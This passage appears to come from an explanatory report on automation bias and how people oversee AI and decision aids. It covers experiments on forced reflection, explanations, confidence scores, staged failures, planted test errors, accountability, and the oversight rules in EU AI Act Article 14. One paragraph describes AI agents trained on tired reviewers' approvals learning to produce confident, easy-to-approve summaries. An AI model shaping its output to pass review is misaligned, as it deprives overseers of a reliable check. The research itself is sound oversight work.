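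0.15(1 − a) > 0.08a

where a is the aid's accuracy. The two sides are equal when a is 0.15/0.23, or about 65%.

| Aid's accuracy | Errors avoided per 1,000 decisions | Errors added per 1,000 decisions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 40 | 35 fewer errors |
| 65% | 52 | 52 | About none |
| 80% | 30 | 64 | 34 more errors |
| 90% | 15 | 72 | 57 more errors |

The break-even point changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the step is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more than 4.8 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. The break-even point also changes if people can still reach the right answer after rejecting correct advice. If half of them do, perhaps because the case goes to a colleague, the step is worthwhile as long as the aid is less than about 79% accurate. These calculations leave out the reviewer's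 time.

Counting how often people follow an aid can't show whether a measure worked. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. Those people could be right in every case or in only a third, depending on which advice they reject.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

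A person who has not yet seen the advice has to look at the evidence herself, which is why a hospital might blind a second reader to the first reader's conclusion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea of forcing people to think from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before settling on a diagnosis. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

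In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forced-thought designs, participants either chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it, depending on the design.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forced thought |
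|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Participants followed 64% of the wrong suggestions in the ordinary designs and 48% in the forced-thought designs. Those in the forced-thought designs still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. The three forced-thought designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

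Forced thought did not significantly change accuracy over all the meals. The AI's suggestions were wrong for a quarter of them, so the averages imply that forced thought raised accuracy by 19 points on those meals and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. By the same arithmetic as before, it would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about four times in five.

Participants found the forced-thought designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by customer satisfaction might pick the less safe one. With the forced-thought designs, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

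Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three such steps did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

#### Changing one's mind afterwards

People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, as radiologists did in about a third of cases in an experiment described earlier. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which used the same kind of task as the earlier pathology experiment, people who had made their own estimate moved about halfway towards the AI's figure on average, whether or not this improved the estimate. This shows that making an estimate first gives limited protection against a bad figure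 from the AI. The movement is not in itself a sign of bias, because moving halfway is the best policy if the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

When the aid is good, reviewers who decide before seeing its advice may lose some of its benefit. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians using conventional resources alone scored 75% on diagnostic cases, those who got the AI's opinion after forming their own scored 82%, and those who got it first scored 85%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 points. The AI alone scored 87%, so most of its advice was worth taking.

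Deciding first also takes time, because the person has to do the whole task before the aid can help. Even a 30-second wait per image would add 100 minutes to a 200-image session.

#### Advice on request

Showing advice only on request should save time, since people can skip it on easy cases. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. The AI's answer appeared with the photographs in half of the trials. In the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, and they did so in about a quarter of those trials.

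Overall accuracy was similar under the two arrangements. When participants had to ask for the AI's verdict, they did slightly worse on pairs it got right and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Each person saw only six pairs that the AI got wrong under each arrangement, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Participants also agreed with the AI more when they had asked for its verdict, which offset some of the independence they gained by not always seeing it.

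Being able to ask an AI for advice may also make people less willing to decline to answer. In one experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 17% of the time without AI advice and 1% when they could ask for it. Paying them for accuracy did not significantly change either figure. This would matter in a hospital or software team where a reviewer is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a colleague.

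### Explaining the advice

In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, even though designers add explanations to help people see when advice rests on a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence rather than examining what it says. Accepting more advice can still reduce errors if the AI is accurate enough, but it doesn't help people catch the AI's mistakes.

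According to *AI Watchdog*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found across five studies with 731 participants that explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This fits the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, because a good explanation makes checking easier.

If software warns a doctor about a drug allergy and highlights the line in her patient's record that lists it, she can confirm the warning in seconds instead of searching the whole record. But if software flags a shadow on a scan as suspicious and gives its irregular edge as the reason, a radiologist has to examine the shadow about as carefully as she would have without the explanation.

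Explanations that make people more critical of an AI's answers can also lead them to rely on it too little. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites experiments in which contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's answer with an alternative, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. It also cites a 2025 paper by He and colleagues in which showing people the steps of the AI's work reduced blind reliance but could cause under-reliance. In work on spotting disinformation, free-text explanations could make non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

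### Showing how confident the aid is

A confidence score should direct a person's effort to the cases where the aid is most likely to be wrong. Suppose software judges 1,000 cases, showing 95% confidence on 800 and 60% on the other 200, and both figures are accurate. It makes 40 errors in the first group and 80 in the second. A reviewer who checks only the second group can catch two-thirds of the errors by looking at a fifth of the cases. The drawback is that she has good reason to skim the other 800, which contain the remaining 40 errors.

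Experiments have found that showing an aid's certainty can both help and harm. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing the aid's certainty improved diagnosis, but clinicians' performance fell when the certainty shown was high. In another study, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. In the 2025 fact-checking experiment described earlier, people also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high.

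Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. Participants did not do significantly better with it than with an explanation alone. Kokje and colleagues describe three earlier face-matching studies that gave participants a score for how similar the two faces were. None found that the scores made people less likely to follow wrong advice.

*First Impressions* cites a more favourable result by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in a model. But better calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions, because a reviewer may know which cases are doubtful and still be unable to tell which of them the aid got wrong.

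### Withholding advice where the aid is weak

Software could also give no advice on the kinds of case it handles badly. Suppose people accept 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, as in the first example, and are right 80% of the time on their own. If the aid's accuracy on some kind of case is g, their accuracy with its advice is

0.9g + 0.6(1 − g)

This is below 80% when g is less than two-thirds, so people would do better on those cases without the advice.

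A model's low confidence does not reliably show when its advice will do harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and was right on only 46. Showing people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 questions. On the 76 it got wrong, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not, yet their accuracy still rose by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points. Withholding the answers would therefore have removed a clear benefit, and there was no sign that it would have prevented harm.

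People may also respond differently to advice when an aid advises on only some decisions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise selectively, and got advice on only some decisions. Self-rated experts accepted more of the advice when it was selective, while other participants tended to accept less. Selective advice also slowed the decline in self-rated experts' acceptance over repeated decisions. The researchers attribute this to participants being relieved of having to reconcile the AI's opinion with their own every time.

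The experiment withheld advice at random to isolate people's reactions to selective advice, so it did not test the benefit of removing bad advice. Because all the advice was sound, accepting more of it could only help. If the aid had sometimes been wrong, the same experts might have accepted more of its errors too.

People also need to know why an aid has marked nothing. If software leaves an image unmarked because it can't assess the image, a radiologist may take the lack of marks as a sign of health, as readers in the mammography experiments seem to have done. An explicit message that the software has made no assessment would avoid this, though it would give her one more notice to read.

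### Giving reasons before approval

Someone approving an AI agent's work usually can't decide on her own answer before seeing the agent's, because she would have to do the job herself. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that she answer questions before approving something important, such as what evidence would change her mind or "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest that agents require explicit verification before consequential actions, and perhaps offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

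Mitchell and colleagues' article, released in August 2026, argues that supervising agents wears down the skills that supervision requires. They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers may unintentionally teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. The article is a position paper that draws on earlier research. It does not test its proposals, and it calls on other researchers to evaluate them.

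In the closest test, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most critical step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked a button to proceed.

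Participants who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors. They missed statistically significantly fewer than the group that considered a failed step, but not the control group. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that identifying assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, although those who answered it missed the most errors.

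In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, identifying assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than the control, which seems to contradict the main result. The analysis also reverses the ranking of the tasks, making those with errors look easier than those without. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the analysis would favour identifying assumptions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction. The researchers also asked people about the AI's assumptions, whereas Mitchell and colleagues propose asking people for their own reasons for approving.

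Asking reviewers to give a reason for every approval would take too long. OpenAI's illustrative sample, described in the previous section, had 720 actions that needed review. At 30 seconds each, writing the reasons would take one person six hours. Writing them only for the 7 actions that the automated reviewer refused would take three and a half minutes. Even then, the person could copy a reason from the agent's own fluent explanation, and the record would look the same as if she had thought it through herself.

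### Effects that build up over time

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but the format of the advice may also affect how people check after longer use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, which found that people relied more on an AI over time when it was built for immediate efficiency, especially when it gave direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it does not show how large the effect was.

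If this result holds up, a short trial could favour the wrong design, because direct answers save time immediately and the harm comes later. Replacing direct answers with conversations may not solve the problem. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which conversations improved people's reliance compared with fixed explanations, but also research in which they led people to follow an AI that was wrong.

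People who find checking tedious may stop doing it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, which would have left about 15 seconds for each, and found this frustrating and ineffective.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week. The tutors found the reviews repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

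In the ninth week the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations to choose which to review, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written. Tutors liked the filter because it let them pick more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher. But seven also rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before, and the tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered.

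The tutors had some reason to doubt it, since the course used their feedback only once, and better screens could not fix that. With eight tutors and no comparison group, the study can't separate the effects of the changes from those of practice or the approaching end of term. It also measured how the work felt rather than how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. The filter could have made them more attentive or led them to skip dull conversations that contained some of the errors.

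## Training, test errors, workload and accountability

Besides redesigning the screen, an organisation can change how it trains reviewers, how much other work it gives them and what it holds them responsible for. The easiest measure is to warn reviewers that the aid sometimes fails. Several of the experiments described earlier included such a warning, but many participants still followed the aid's wrong advice or overlooked problems it had not flagged.

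### Warning people or letting them see a failure

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe a 2008 experiment that compared a warning with first-hand experience. They taught 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and excluded one from the analysis for not following instructions. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They also had two small side tasks.

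The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenters gave feedback so that the students knew. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

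| | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Each group had about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap at the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance. The gap had closed by the second missed fault, probably because the warned students had now seen the aid fail too. Exposure to failures in training therefore taught people something they would otherwise have learned from the aid's first failure at work, and it is most valuable where that failure could kill someone.

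Exposure to failures did not reduce commission errors. The aid had already failed twice in the same session when it misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, yet about three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Four in five of these students had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. During the first nine faults, students who later rejected the diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had opened 49%.

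An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, produced the opposite pattern. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not check the system more while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people came to distrust the function that had failed and went on trusting the other. That is reasonable if the two functions are independent, but it means training has to include every kind of failure that matters.

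In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether people who have seen an aid give one wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow the next. All 88 students in this experiment knew that the aid was imperfect. For half of them, it gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and another at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones. For the other half, only the final diagnosis was wrong. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The difference was statistically significant, though it is based on 11 errors in total.

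Among students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen a failure opened 97% of the relevant readings, while the others opened 92%. The gap lasted for the whole two hours, and the extra checking did not take significantly more time.

The students who had only been warned made far fewer commission errors here than in the 2008 experiment. This may be because they all had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand before taking part, but that is only a guess, since the two experiments also differed in other ways.

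Trainees will rarely see an aid fail in ordinary practice. If an aid handles 99% of faults correctly, a trainee who works through ten faults has about a 10% chance of seeing it fail. A trainer therefore has to stage the failures. A failure rate of two in ten is much higher than the trainee will meet at work, so the trainer should also tell her the real rate. Bainbridge had objected that artificial failures would teach operators to distrust a system. Trust did fall sharply after the early failure in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment. It then recovered slowly as the aid worked correctly, but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure.

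The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means eliminate, since some students in every group made errors, but they also show that the right training can reduce errors substantially. Even instruction may help if it is specific. In the experiment by Skitka et al. with one- and two-person crews, students taught specifically about automation bias made fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors.

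### Manual practice and competing work

People can also stay familiar with a task by doing it themselves from time to time. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation like the one in which constant automation had made people miss failures. Some participants did the automated monitoring task by hand for a while in the middle of the session. After the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had used it throughout.

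Manual practice has an advantage over staged failures because it shows people what faults look like without giving them a false idea of how often the machine fails. It may also preserve skill, which automation can erode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall, a condition that automation had made rare. Reviewers later asked whether pilots had come to depend too much on such automation.

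The drawback of manual periods is that people work without the aid. Suppose a hospital's radiologists misjudge 15% of difficult scans with software and 20% without it. If the hospital turns the software off for one in 20 of these scans, it should expect 2.5 extra errors per 1,000. To make up for them, occasional unaided reading would have to reduce errors on the other 950 scans from about 142 to 140. That is a small improvement, but nobody has shown that it happens. The hospital would at least learn how well its radiologists read alone, which it needs to know to judge whether the software helps.

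Reducing competing work has stronger support. In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored the automation well when they had no other task. Cymek cites two more studies in which people worked with a machine as a partner. In one, people reduced their effort on the shared task more when their workload was high. In the other, they noticed fewer of the machine's errors when they had several tasks instead of one.

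An aid may not free enough attention for people to check it, though managers may assume it does. In the 1999 flight experiment, students with the aid steered no better than students without it, and Skitka reports that they found the work just as difficult. An employer who installs an aid and then adds other duties may therefore leave people less time to check it than they had for the original task.

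The best time to reduce an operator's workload is when something goes wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that operators usually have to take over because the process is already behaving oddly, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment. A plant can name someone in advance to handle the operator's other tasks as soon as an alarm sounds. Permanently removing all the other work is less attractive because monitoring then occupies one person full-time, and attention to a screen on which very little happens fades within about half an hour.

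### Test errors

The training experiments followed people for a few hours at most, so they do not show how long the benefit lasts. An organisation can keep exposing people to failures by planting known errors, called test errors, in their normal work and recording whether people catch them. In Anthropic's coding study, the testers who received a planted dangerous command faced this kind of test.

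Airports routinely do this when they screen baggage. Cymek describes how the X-ray machine inserts fake threats into the images, a measure called threat image projection. For example, a screener might see the outline of a gun in a suitcase that contains only clothes. If she flags the bag, the computer displays a message that the gun was fake, and she checks the image again with the gun removed. If she passes the bag, the computer shows her what she missed.

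The fakes make threats seem more common. Suppose a screener sees 1,000 bags a day and one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon. She will see a real weapon about once every 100 working days, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are that rare. If the machine inserts a fake into the image of one bag in 100, she sees ten apparent threats a day. She also gets feedback on each of them, whereas she would probably never learn that she had missed a real weapon.

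The third benefit is a measure of how well she detects threats. Suppose she catches 54 of 60 test errors, or 90%. With only 60 test errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 96%, so she might be missing as few as one threat in 25 or as many as one in five. A colleague who catches 50 of 60 (83%) may be just as good. If she caught 216 of 240, also 90%, the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%.

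Collecting that many results takes a long time when reviewers handle few cases. If a reviewer handles 30 cases a day and one in 50 is a test, she needs about 100 working days to reach 60 tests. By then her performance may have changed. An organisation can pool a team's results to get an answer sooner, but the pooled figure will not show which reviewers need help.

#### When people can recognise the fakes

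The confidence interval allows for chance, but not for fakes that differ from real threats. A fake gun may have unnaturally sharp edges, float in an impossible position or come from a small library that screeners have learned by heart. If a screener recognises a share s of the fakes as fakes and catches a share d of the rest, her measured detection rate is

s + (1 − s)d

If a screener recognises 40% of the fake threats as fakes and actually detects 70% of threats, her score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. Adding more fakes of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. Recognisable fakes also weaken the other two benefits, because she can learn to look for fakes while real threats remain just as rare.

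The score also covers only the kinds of error that the organisation plants. The Berlin students who had learned to look for missed faults still accepted a wrong diagnosis, but they would have scored well on a test made up of missed faults. A programme for checking an AI agent's code would need to include errors that the automated tests do not catch, since programmers overlooked those most often.

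Unlike ordinary exercises, test errors can do harm if everyone misses them, so the organisation must be able to remove each one before it does any. It should also count false alarms, because a screener who flags every bag would catch all 60 fakes.

#### Why the override rate is not a substitute

Organisations often count how many of an aid's recommendations people reject, because the computer records it automatically. This override rate depends on how often the aid is wrong as well as on how carefully people check:

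override rate = q·d + (1 − q)·r

Here q is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and r is the share of right recommendations that they reject. The table shows three invented teams that each override 50 of 1,000 recommendations.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 | 10 |
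| Wrong recommendations overridden | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 150 | 10 |

Teams A, B and C all have an override rate of 5%, but Team A catches every error, Team B catches a quarter of them, and Team C catches none and rejects only good advice.

A change in the override rate is equally hard to interpret. Suppose people reject 80% of wrong advice and 1% of right advice. If a software update cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, the override rate falls from 8.9% to 2.6%, even though people are checking as carefully as before. A manager who saw only the falling override rate might conclude that they had become complacent. Test errors avoid this problem because whoever planted them knows which advice was wrong.

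### Holding people accountable

A person who has to answer for missed errors has more reason to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students on simulated flights like those in their 1999 experiment. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as steering, did not have this effect. The benefit therefore depends on what people are accountable for, and judging radiologists by how many scans they read an hour would probably not make them check more carefully.

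In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little to their sense of accountability. But pilots who said that they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This link came from an analysis after the fact, and it may exist because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

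Accountability can also distort decisions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who answer to someone else often try harder and decide better, but can decide worse when they try to anticipate what that person wants. A radiologist whose manager complains about unnecessary recalls may start to pass doubtful images as normal, just as tennis officials became more willing to call balls in.

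A decision aid may weaken its user's feeling of responsibility. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes this as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested a strong form of decision support. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, each with six possible actions and a few seconds to choose. Depending on the group, a supposed AI left all six available or blocked unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the options. In the first nine emergencies, a correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

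Participants with only one available action chose correctly more often and decided faster than the others, but they felt that they were less responsible for the crash, had contributed less to it and had understood the situation less well. Participants with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or felt responsibility. Blocking four of the six actions therefore brought no detectable gain, perhaps because the AI removed the least suitable actions first, which few people would have chosen anyway.

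The people with one option were arguably right to feel less responsible, since their only alternative was to reject it, which would not have resolved the emergency. They did so in only about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues cite an argument by Sterz and others that such pseudo-choices do not amount to effective oversight. An organisation that wants the safest result might block every unsafe action and accept that the person decides nothing, but it should then not blame that person for the outcome. Because the AI was reliable until the last emergency, the experiment does not show whether people who feel less responsible also catch fewer of its errors.

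### Two missile systems with different rules

Formal procedures determine much of this before anyone uses the system. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Depending on the mode, each can leave identification to people, identify threats but wait for someone to order an attack, or fire automatically unless someone stops it.

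Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for the Patriot missile system because a ballistic missile leaves an operator very little time to decide. The default determines what happens when the operator does nothing. An inattentive operator lets a mistaken attack go ahead if the system fires automatically, or lets a real missile through if it waits for an order.

Critics also said that Patriot training consisted of rote drills that gave little practice in judgement. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews further reason to trust it. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was waiting for an order and a person confirmed the wrong target, so requiring human approval did not prevent them. A 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including the system's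 operating philosophy, displays and software.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors identify each radar contact, and they can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. Three years earlier, in 1988, the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

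The two cases suggest that an organisation can push people to trust a machine or to trust themselves, and that either can end in disaster. They are only weak evidence that doctrine caused the errors, because the systems had different missions, the comparison involves only a few incidents, and both crews were at war. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it cannot show what that crew had learned.

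The same manual set a decision threshold by requiring sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact did not give the correct electronic reply. A rule like this makes the crew less likely to let an attacker through and more likely to shoot down an aircraft with a faulty transmitter. Whoever writes the rule makes that trade-off in advance, and the crew cannot fully undo it by being more vigilant.

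### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI for purposes such as hiring and biometric identification, as well as AI in some products that other safety laws regulate. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output ("automation bias" in the article).

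These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The experiments with the spacecraft simulation show that awareness may achieve little. Every student in the 2008 experiment knew that the aid could fail, but 80% of those who had only this warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. A provider could meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual or with staged failures in training. The article does not specify which, though it requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

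Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm.

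The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, it can be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log would not show whether the second person had studied the faces or just confirmed a colleague's decision, in the same way that two nurses' signatures on a drug chart do not show whether the second nurse checked independently.

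Two people who check matches separately may still make the same mistakes, because the false matches that software proposes are mostly of people who look alike. Suppose the software proposes 50 false matches and each person wrongly confirms 20% of them. One person would let 10 through. Requiring both people to confirm each match would reduce that to 2 if their errors were independent, but only to 6 if the correlation between their errors were 0.5.

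The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not require anyone to measure that share. A police force could measure it by mixing known false matches into the normal flow and recording each overseer's verdict before the two confer. With 60 such tests, it could calculate a rough detection rate for each overseer and count how often both confirmed the same false match.
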